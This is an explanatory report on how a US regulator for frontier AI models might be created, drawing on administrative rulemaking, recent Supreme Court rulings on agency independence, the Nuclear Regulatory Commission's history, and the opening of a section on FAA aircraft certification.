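# Creating an AI Safety Regulator: Agency Rulemaking and Its Alternatives

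## What a regulatory agency is and how it makes rules

A regulatory agency is a public body with its own staff and legal power over one industry or one kind of risk. Legislatures set up agencies for subjects that are too technical, or change too often, to settle in a single statute, such as aircraft, banks, medicines and nuclear reactors. In the United States, agency rules bind firms just as acts of Congress do, and they are far more numerous. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) cites an estimate that agency officials write more than nine in ten of the country's laws.

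Policymakers in Washington have not settled whether an agency of this kind should regulate frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They disagree about who should set and enforce safety rules for these models, and by what procedure. Several bills in Congress propose a standing regulator, a permanent body created by statute with power to make or enforce binding rules in one field. Another option is executive-led oversight, in which the president uses orders, existing powers and negotiation, without a new statute. Companies could also police themselves through a body they fund, public experts could test models without the power to issue orders, and states could pass their own laws.

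### The powers an agency can have

"Regulation" covers several different powers, and a proposal for an AI agency can include only some of them. Agencies get most of their reach from rulemaking, the issuing of general rules with the force of law. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, sets rules for how websites must obtain a parent's consent before collecting a child's data. The U.S. Supreme Court uses this example in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a decision about who controls the FTC.

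Under licensing, a firm needs the government's approval before it builds, sells or releases something. A broadcaster, for example, cannot go on air without a licence from the Federal Communications Commission. Under supervision, officials continuously examine a firm from the inside, as when bank examiners read a bank's loan files and question its risk managers. Case-by-case enforcement starts from a suspected violation by one company. In 2025, for example, the FTC won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon under a law that protects online shoppers.

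Guidance is weaker than any of these. It is an agency's published view of how to comply, such as the Food and Drug Administration's advice to drugmakers on designing trials. Companies may depart from it, though few do so without good reason. An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials. For example, Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to send their important draft rules to the White House for review. Executive orders, including the 2026 order on AI, can reach private companies only through powers that a statute or the Constitution already gives the executive.

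### From statute to final rule

Every rule starts from a statute, because an agency has only the powers Congress has given it. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, describes the next steps. Staff first study the problem and write a concept paper. Once managers approve it, economists, lawyers and technical specialists draft the rule and a preamble explaining the reasons for it. They must also estimate the rule's effect on small businesses, the paperwork it will create and, if its effect on the economy will reach $100 million a year, its costs and benefits.

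The draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, which generally has 90 days to review it. OIRA reviews rules above the $100 million line and rules that raise novel legal or policy issues, so it would almost certainly review a first rule on frontier models. Of the twelve rules in GAO's sample that OIRA reviewed, ten changed during the review, five of them in their binding text. One draft rule would have made dietary supplement manufacturers keep reserve samples for three years, and after the review the requirement was two years.

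Next the agency publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and anyone may send in written comments. Staff answer the comments by changing the rule or explaining why they have not. They then send the result through OIRA again and publish the final rule with its effective date. This procedure, called "notice and comment", is set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

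Opponents can then sue. Judges ask whether the statute allows the rule, whether the agency followed the procedure, and whether its reasoning holds up or was "arbitrary and capricious". The prospect of a lawsuit affects every earlier step. Richard Pierce's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) recounts how courts have thrown out proposals that differed too much from the final rule or failed to disclose a study the agency later relied on. An agency therefore needs the rule nearly finished before it asks for comments. Congress asked for a "concise general" explanation of each rule, but agencies now write hundreds of pages for a major one. The process is awkward for AI because, if the evidence about models changes between the proposal and the final rule, an agency that wants to use the new evidence may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

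An agency may skip the proposal if it has "good cause", which under the Act means that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then often issues an interim final rule, which is binding immediately but may be revised after the agency takes comments. In a separate review, GAO found that agencies often invited comments on major rules they had issued without a proposal, but did not always respond to them. Congress can also exempt a rule from the proposal step by statute. For 84 of the 123 major rules in that review, agencies cited a statute that required or allowed them to skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline too short for a proposal.

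The good cause exception is of limited use for a technology that is always changing. Courts read it narrowly, and an agency that treated every new model as an emergency would be unlikely to persuade a judge for long. The exception also removes only the work that comes after a proposal is published. In GAO's sample, the Food and Drug Administration published the proposed and final versions of a rule on ozone-depleting substances on the same day, but the rule still took eleven months, all before publication.

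### How long it takes, and whether procedure is to blame

GAO timed sixteen rules from initiation to final publication and found an average of just over four years. The four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, averaged just over one year; those from the Department of Transportation, just over three; those from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), five and a half; and those from the Food and Drug Administration, seven, including a rule on drug labels that took almost fourteen. These figures are rough because the sample was small, GAO did not treat it as representative, and the agencies estimated the starting dates. A larger count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reported in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), found an average of about two and a half years for "economically significant" rules, roughly those above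 the $100 million line, and almost four years at the EPA. That count measured time only from a rule's first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda.

Many administrative lawyers blame slow rulemaking on the procedure agencies must follow. Their argument is called the ossification thesis, after a term coined at a Duke Law School conference in 1990. They argue that since the 1970s courts, presidents and Congress have each added requirements to rulemaking, until agencies can no longer issue the rules the public needs in reasonable time and look for ways to avoid rulemaking altogether. Some have proposed drastic remedies, such as ending judicial review of rules.

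Yackee and Yackee thought the ossification thesis was widely believed on little evidence. They collected all 2,718 notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior issued from 1950 to 1990 and compared the years before 1976 with the supposedly ossified years after. The difference in speed was small. The department finished most rules within a year of the proposal and the vast majority within two, and it kept issuing historically large numbers of them. An earlier study, Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and even found signs that procedural constraints speed rules up, at least at first. A 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, described in a review in the law journal Jotwell, similarly found barely any link between White House review and delay.

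Pierce had three replies. First, the Yackees measured time from the proposal, after much of the work is over. A study of ninety EPA rules by Wendy Wagner and colleagues had found about four years of work before the proposal and a year and a half after it. The average times for each phase in GAO's four EPA rules are almost exactly the same. Second, the courts had begun to burden rulemaking well before 1975, so a comparison across that year tests little. Third, ossification is a problem for the hundred or so rules each year that are both costly and controversial, while agencies issue thousands of minor rules without trouble. Pierce admitted that he had described the thesis too broadly in the past, and that no one had yet systematically studied how long those hundred rules take.

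That leaves the general question open, but a rule for frontier models would clearly belong among the hundred. It would be expensive and contested, and the companies opposing it could afford to sue. It could reasonably be expected to take two to five years, long enough for several generations of models to be released and replaced. The SEC's figures suggest that such delay isn't inevitable, since its rules also went through notice and comment, but the SEC was then exempt from OIRA review.

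Statutory deadlines speed up rulemaking somewhat. *A Race for the Regs* found that between 1997 and 2014, agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, and faster still when a statute set a deadline. In a shorter version of *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce objects that agencies rarely meet such deadlines, though an agency may work faster under a deadline and still miss it.

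### The case for agencies and the case against

The classic argument for agencies dates from the Progressive Era and the New Deal. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who opposes it, summarizes it in a concurring opinion in *Slaughter*. Scholars such as Woodrow Wilson and James Landis held that a legislature of generalists could no longer keep up with modern industry. They thought government needed technical experts who could turn broad statutes into workable detail, who were somewhat removed from party politics, and who had enough power to act. Long fixed terms would provide continuity by letting commissioners learn a field and outlast the president who appointed them.

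Early experience gave the idea some support. Pierce, drawing on the legal historian Jerry Mashaw, writes that Congress responded to a series of steamboat explosions by creating a board of inspectors in 1852 that could write rules for boilers and license the people who ran them. Within five years the board had taken the steps needed to make explosions rarer. But it didn't have to follow any procedures except giving reasons, and federal courts didn't review its decisions, so its speed is weak evidence of what an agency could do today.

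Besides slowness, another classic objection is regulatory capture, the drift of a regulator toward serving the firms it oversees. The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that commissions begin with zeal and public attention, lose both over time, and end up protecting the industry they were meant to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. His evidence included state limits on truck weights and the licensing of occupations. In both accounts, capture can happen without bribery. A rule may be worth billions to a few firms and very little to any one member of the public, so it is the firms that take part in rulemaking, bringing lawyers and data. Officials depend on that data, and some hope for a job in the industry later.

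Gorsuch's history of the FTC includes a commissioner who fits the pattern of capture. William Humphrey, a former congressman, joined the commission in 1925 with party loyalty as his main qualification. He had close ties to northwestern lumber interests that an FTC investigation had recently embarrassed. But people tend to call an agency captured whenever they dislike what it does. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 volume on capture, ask for proof that industry pressure moved a policy away from the public interest. The conditions for capture are clear in AI, where a handful of developers hold most of the technical knowledge. Stigler's suspicion would apply especially to a licensing scheme, because the largest developers could best afford to comply.

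The remaining objection is that agencies are not accountable enough. Voters cannot dismiss a commissioner, and for ninety years presidents often could not either. Wilson and Landis counted this distance from politics as a strength, but critics consider it a fault. Their objection became part of constitutional law in June 2026.

### What the courts now allow

Three lines of Supreme Court decisions would constrain a new AI agency. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress. An existing agency that built an AI licensing system on an old consumer protection or trade statute would therefore run a serious risk of losing in court.

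*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerns smaller gaps in statutes. For forty years, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance to define a term, and courts will then check that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly.

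Together these decisions make an AI statute hard to draft. If the statute itself defines a frontier model, say by the amount of computing power used in training, the law is clear but may soon be out of date. Drafters can instead have the agency set and revise the definition, which keeps it current, but the statute must grant that power explicitly. The grant must also not be too broad, because in *Slaughter* Gorsuch urges the Court to revive limits on how much lawmaking power Congress may delegate.

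*Slaughter* concerns who can fire an agency's leaders. In the traditional American sense, an independent agency is one whose heads the president can remove only for cause, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court upheld that protection for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), after Franklin Roosevelt fired Commissioner William Humphrey. In March 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026 the Court sided with the president by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

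Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, based his argument on the opening of Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. He reasoned that officers who carry out the law exercise the president's power and must answer to the president, which they do only if the president can dismiss them. He cited the debates of the First Congress in 1789 and *Myers v. United States* (1926) as support. *Humphrey's Executor* had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". The majority rejected those labels and said the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. Roberts also argued that independence does not take politics out of an agency but mostly makes it more dependent on Congress, citing a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who was among the dissenters.

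Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She noted that the Constitution has no clause on removal apart from impeachment, and that the founding generation disagreed about it. Congress had been creating such commissions since 1887. It had relied on the Court's approval for ninety years, and had given the commissions great power because no president fully controlled them. Sotomayor argued that without protection from removal, the other safeguards fail too. For example, a president can defeat a requirement of bipartisan membership by firing everyone from the other party. She listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies now exposed.

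Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared part of this worry. Gorsuch wrote that the agencies' powers to make rules and judge disputes have passed to the president. Congress will find it hard to take them back, since a president can veto the attempt.

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made one exception. It held five to four that governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their for-cause protection, and that the president must give a governor notice and a hearing before removing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on history, because the Federal Reserve descends from the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation kept outside presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the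 two rulings. The Research Service suggests that other agencies may now need a founding-era predecessor to claim the same treatment. It is hard to think of one for AI, since even the steamboat inspectors came sixty years too late to qualify.

### What is left of independence

An AI commission could still have several members, fixed terms and seats for both parties. But if it wrote binding rules or took companies to court, the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. The White House also has other ways to control agencies. Gorsuch notes that a 2025 executive order extended OIRA review to many independent agencies, which probably ends the exemption behind the SEC's short timelines, and that a 2026 rule removed job protection from tens of thousands of positions across the government.

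Congress still has some ways to resist presidential control of an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting when too few members remain, and supermajority votes, which would force the president's party to win over at least one member of the other. Both slow an agency or stop it from acting, which is a serious drawback in regulating AI. Congress could instead create an agency without binding power. The majority in *Slaughter* left room for independent bodies that exercise no executive power, and referred to earlier case law on powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that only tested models and published the results might therefore keep its independence, while one that could block a release almost certainly could not.

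So the president is now in charge under both an "independent agency" and "executive-led" oversight. A standing regulator still adds powers that come from statute, a budget and staff for one subject, and a procedure that binds the president's appointees too. The next president can end an executive order by signing another, but an agency that wants to repeal a rule must normally go through notice and comment again and give reasons that survive in court. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court threw out the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in cars.

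## Nuclear power: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States. Nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear plant there without its permission, which makes it a clear American example of how licensing can affect a technology. Supporters of licences for frontier models can cite the safety record of American reactors, while opponents can cite how few reactors Americans have built since the NRC opened.

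### One agency with two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime atomic bomb program. At first only the government could own reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own them too. It also gave the AEC two duties that were hard to combine: encouraging a nuclear power industry and protecting the public from its accidents.

By the early 1970s the conflict was hard to ignore. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was making "a mockery" of a new law on environmental review. The next year the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to keep a reactor's core from melting if the reactor loses its cooling water. Several of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted the systems would work as well as the agency assumed.

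The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Its weapons and research work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Its regulatory staff became the NRC, which opened in January 1975 with mostly the same people and rules.

The NRC has five commissioners, who serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It can write binding rules, grant or refuse licences, inspect plants, fine their owners and order reactors shut down. Its budget for fiscal 2025 was $944.1 million, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). The NRC recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates.

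### From application to licence

A company usually meets NRC staff well before it applies, to explain the design and find out which rules will cause trouble. The application describes the reactor and the site, and analyses how the plant would behave in many possible accidents. Staff engineers first check that it is complete enough to review. They then go through it chapter by chapter, send the company written questions, audit its calculations and sometimes run their own. They end with a safety evaluation report and a separate environmental review. The legal test is "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public, which does not require the staff to find that it is free of risk.

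The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts that Congress established, reviews the staff's work and gives the commission its own opinion. People who live near the site, state governments and advocacy groups can ask for a hearing before a licensing board, which normally has three members and includes technical experts as well as lawyers. The commissioners hear appeals from the board's decisions. The NRC issues the licence if the application passes these stages.

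Oversight continues for as long as the plant runs. Resident inspectors, who are NRC employees with offices at the plant, watch the control room, walk through the buildings and check repairs. The NRC has traditionally posted at least two at each site and moved them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. An operator that wants to change something its licence covers must apply for an amendment.

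The agency has two main routes to a licence. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes both as largely tailored to big water-cooled reactors. Under Part 50 of the agency's regulations, the older route, a company gets a construction permit first and an operating licence years later. Under Part 52, which dates from 1989, it can get both at once. By the time officials make their full safety review under Part 50, the company has already spent most of the money, and officials are reluctant to order major changes. A review of a frontier model just before release would have the same problem, because the developer would already have paid for the training.

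### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. Misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but J. Samuel Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

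President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) concluded that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it neglected safety as a whole. Officials often labelled a problem "generic" if it affected several plants, which let them license each plant without solving it. In 1976, the advisory committee had recommended studying more kinds of accident before the Three Mile Island reactor started up. Staff classed the matter as generic, and the NRC licensed the reactor two years later without resolving it.

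The NRC also mainly reviewed equipment it had classed as "safety-related". That class excluded the relief valve that stuck open, because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and it excluded the second valve because the relief valve was in front of it. Inspection was also weak. Shortly before the accident, the plant's principal inspector completed one inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

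The most damaging finding was that the NRC already had a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, had also cut off emergency cooling during an incident with a stuck valve. The NRC listed the event under "valve malfunction" in its published account and left out what the operators had done. An NRC inspector saw the danger and spent about five months trying to interest colleagues. One week before the accident, he went directly to two commissioners, who took him seriously. Companies were constantly sending the NRC incident reports, but no one had the job of reading them systematically. Any AI law that requires developers to report incidents could fail in the same way unless it also pays for people to analyse the reports.

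The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It set up an office to study operating experience, required better control rooms and operator training, and extended its new resident inspector program to every plant. The Kemeny Commission also wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners, who it thought had isolated themselves from licensing and management. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chair more power over the staff.

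### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, having learned that one badly run plant could ruin all of them. INPO is a nonprofit that sets standards above the legal minimum and checks whether its members meet them. Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it continuously.

INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from competing utilities. Around 2011, these teams covered 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The team observes the work and writes a confidential report, and the plant receives an overall numerical score. Chief executives must attend a meeting about the results, where those whose plants scored poorly explain why to their peers. One utility chief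 told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's CEO calls, you call him back immediately.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. INPO's members have authorized it to share its reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities jointly own. The ratings firm AM Best says this company underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities, so a plant with a bad report has no obvious competitor to turn to. If a member still refuses to improve, INPO can go to the member's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership.

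Even so, INPO has relied on the NRC's power to close a plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, gives the example of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's leaders soon left.

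NRC inspectors and INPO evaluators also both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that staff had let the plant postpone an inspection partly to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The watchdog group POGO had already accused the NRC, in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years.

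Still, the record since 1979 is good overall. INPO puts the median plant's capability factor, roughly the share of its maximum output that it is able to produce, above 93 percent. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026) summarizes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns. INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the NRC's new rules, since both were responses to the same accident.

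INPO's model may not survive as new companies start building reactors. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors was in INPO's program for suppliers. Many of the newcomers have never run a plant, and some regard membership as more red tape. NRC chair Ho Nieh has justified plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". His argument is reasonable for the existing utilities but poor for companies that have not joined INPO.

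### NuScale and the problem of new designs

The NRC employs many specialists, but its rules also have to fit what companies now want to build. The usual test case is NuScale Power, an Oregon company with a small reactor that factories would make in modules. Water circulates through the reactor without pumps, and the safety systems do not need electricity. But the coolant is ordinary water, so the design was closer to the NRC's experience than many other new ones.

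NuScale took about fifteen years to get its reactor design certified. It started working toward approval in 2008, according to thinc.blog (2023), and applied in December 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, and its staff finished their safety review in August 2020. The NRC certified the design in January 2023, the seventh cleared in the United States, as Fortune (2023) reported.

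According to NuScale Power's 2020 announcement, the application ran to more than 12,000 pages, with over 2 million more pages of supporting material for NRC audits, and the company spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labor preparing it. Federal funding helped, and the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* puts it at more than $400 million since 2014. The $500 million, often quoted as the price of regulation, includes engineering and testing that a careful builder would have needed anyway. NuScale did not say how much it would have spent without the NRC.

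In *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), NRC staff assessed how they had handled NuScale's application. They had met their 42-month schedule, but they blamed much of the extra work on NuScale, which had applied before it finished designing some of the piping or testing a new valve in the emergency cooling system. The tests then forced design changes during the review. A licensing body for AI would constantly face such changes, since developers keep changing a model until its release and often afterwards.

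The staff also admitted faults of their own. They had divided the application among specialist branches, so reviewers didn't always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole plant. For example, reviewers of the electric power chapter for a conventional plant check that backup power will keep the safety systems running. NuScale's safety systems need no power, so reviewers could not judge that chapter until colleagues had finished several others. The NRC also never gave NuScale an estimate of the staff time the review would take, although it bills applicants by the hour.

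NuScale complained that it had no proper way to appeal when staff interpreted a rule more strictly than before, so the burden grew from one applicant to the next. The NRC declined to create an appeal process, replying that applicants could already take a dispute to senior managers or the commissioners. The NRC approved a second, more powerful NuScale design in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. But a design approval does not permit construction. The licence for a site can take another 30 months or longer, Utility Dive reported in 2025.

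### Seven years to write a new rulebook

Reactors cooled by molten salt or gas fit the old rules even less well than NuScale's. Many of those rules prescribe equipment for water-cooled plants, so developers of other types have to request exemptions one by one. In January 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write a "technology-inclusive" alternative by the end of 2027. Such a rule sets the safety level a plant must reach and requires the builder to show how the design meets it.

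Early staff drafts were hundreds of pages long, and developers complained that the new route would be more burdensome than the old ones. The commissioners ordered changes in early 2024, and the NRC published its proposal that October. It issued the final rule, Part 53, in March 2026. The rule took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) calls it the first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989. Companies may still use the older routes, but Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as far more flexible.

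The NRC finished the rule before its statutory deadline but still took more than seven years, even though Congress had asked for the rule and the industry wanted one. One could expect a first rule on frontier models to take two to five years. Nearly six of the NRC's seven years passed before it proposed the rule, so handling public comments faster would have saved little time.

Congress tried again to speed up the agency with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act lowered hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors and loosened government pay rules so that the NRC could compete for specialists. It also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

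### Executive Order 14300

On May 23, 2025, before Part 53 was finished, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It required the NRC to set binding deadlines of at most 18 months for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors, and at most a year for applications to keep running existing ones. The NRC must enforce the deadlines by capping its hourly fees, so it loses money if it is late. The order also called for staff cuts, though it allowed licensing staff to grow, and for reducing the advisory committee to the legal minimum.

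Trump complained that the NRC guards against tiny risks at great cost. His order directed the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to the dose. Trump said the model lacks a sound scientific basis, but the National Academies of Sciences had endorsed it in 2006. He was therefore asking the agency to reopen a scientific question after making clear which answer he preferred.

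The order also says the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". This goes further than the ADVANCE Act, which told the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily, and it restores part of the dual role that Congress took from the AEC in 1974.

Three weeks later Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the NRC under President Biden, without giving a cause. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made such dismissals very hard to challenge. The NRC was also losing staff, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that almost 200 employees had left since January, from a total of somewhat under 3,000. These losses are serious for an agency that was about to rewrite its rules while processing more applications to shorter deadlines. The NRC's 2026 national report describes a new database of employees' skills that will help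 managers spot gaps when qualified people leave.

The order required the NRC to propose a wholesale revision of its rules within nine months, by late February 2026, and to finish it by November 23, 2026. Some large proposals missed the February deadline. In July the NRC published a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, considers it possibly the agency's most consequential in a generation. On September 11 the NRC proposed another overhaul, covering licensing and the oversight of existing plants. That left about ten weeks before the November deadline for public comments, replies and White House review.

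The agency finished narrower rules faster. In April 2026 it proposed letting companies rely on test data from reactors that the Energy or War Departments had already authorized, and it issued the final rule on October 22 after receiving 136 comment submissions. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls this the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Eight days later the NRC finalized a rule meant to settle most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in roughly six months. On November 12 it announced a rule limiting the advisory committee to novel or otherwise safety-significant issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported.

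An agency can complete notice-and-comment rulemaking in under seven months if the president insists and the rule is narrow. It is too early to know whether courts will uphold the new rules, or whether less thorough reviews will miss a problem like the valves at Three Mile Island.

### Did the NRC stop nuclear building?

Executive Order 14300 criticizes the NRC by comparing reactors authorized before and after 1978. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two of the reactors authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

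The physicist Bernard Cohen gave a fuller version of the argument in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He calculated that new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41 percent and the concrete by 27 percent. Worse, the rules kept changing during construction, so crews had to wait for new drawings or tear out finished work. Every delay was expensive because the owner was paying interest on a plant that earned nothing until it was finished. Cohen concluded that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation.

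Reactor orders collapsed too early for the NRC to be the main cause. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, the year the NRC opened. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but after the 1973 oil crisis it grew less than half as fast, so utilities no longer needed the plants. Borrowing also became very expensive for projects that took a decade to build. The rate that banks charged their best customers passed 20 percent in 1980. Regulation may still have contributed, because the AEC had begun to tighten its rules before the NRC opened.

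Later research attributes less of the rise in costs to regulation than Cohen did. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, breaks down five decades of American costs. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Workers on recent projects were also far less productive than the industry had expected. The NRC may still be responsible for some of these costs, since its quality requirements create a need for supervisors and paperwork, and no study can cleanly separate the costs due to regulation from the rest.

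Comparisons with other countries suggest that construction costs depend heavily on how companies build. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. South Korea repeatedly built the same few designs, while American utilities ordered many different ones. Critics have questioned the Korean cost figures, but no one disputes that American utilities failed to standardize.

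The record since 2000 is the strongest evidence against the claim that licensing was the main obstacle. By its own count, the NRC has completed combined licence reviews for 14 new reactors and approved them all. Companies finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. The owners of two more in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Work on the other ten never properly began because cheap natural gas and weak demand made them unattractive. The NRC also certified NuScale's original design, but NuScale's first customers, a group of utilities in the western states, gave up their Idaho project in 2023 because the expected price of the power had risen by more than half.

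Regulation made American reactors more expensive, especially in the years around Three Mile Island, and it probably kept some developers from submitting unusual designs. But high construction costs and weak demand would have stopped most new reactors anyway. AI developers, by contrast, have plenty of demand and capital, so slow licensing could easily become their main constraint. A review of three and a half years is tolerable for a reactor that can run for sixty years, but a frontier model can be out of date within a year.

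## Aviation: certification by the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, inspects factories, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control in the United States. Like the NRC, it can keep a product out of use until the maker shows it is safe. NRC staff review reactor designs themselves, but the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do most of the checking on its behalf. A regulator of frontier models would be tempted to do the same, because AI developers know far more about their models than any government office does.

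### Why accident investigators have their own agency

On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid each other. In April 1958 an Air Force fighter hit another airliner near Las Vegas, and 49 people died. Four months later President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act, which created the FAA to write safety rules and manage the airspace for both civil and military aircraft. The act also told the FAA to promote aviation, so the agency had the same conflict of duties as the AEC. Congress removed most of the promotional duty in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

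Congress left crash investigations to the older Civil Aeronautics Board, then in 1967 transferred them to the new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In 1974 Congress cut the NTSB's remaining ties to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Investigators often have to ask whether the FAA's own rules, inspectors or controllers contributed to a crash, a question the FAA could not credibly answer about itself.

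The NTSB cannot issue safety rules. It determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, which the Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days but may reject. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Within weeks the NTSB found in FAA records 85 serious near misses between helicopters and airliners at that airport since 2021. The FAA had the data but had not spotted the danger, much as the NRC had overlooked the warning from Davis-Besse.

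An investigator for AI accidents could work the same way, with access to company records but no power over releases. After *Slaughter*, such a body would also be more likely than a regulator to keep its independence, although President Trump dismissed NTSB member Alvin Brown in May 2025.

### How the FAA approves an aircraft

The FAA approves a design by issuing a type certificate. This typically takes about five years for an airliner, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017.

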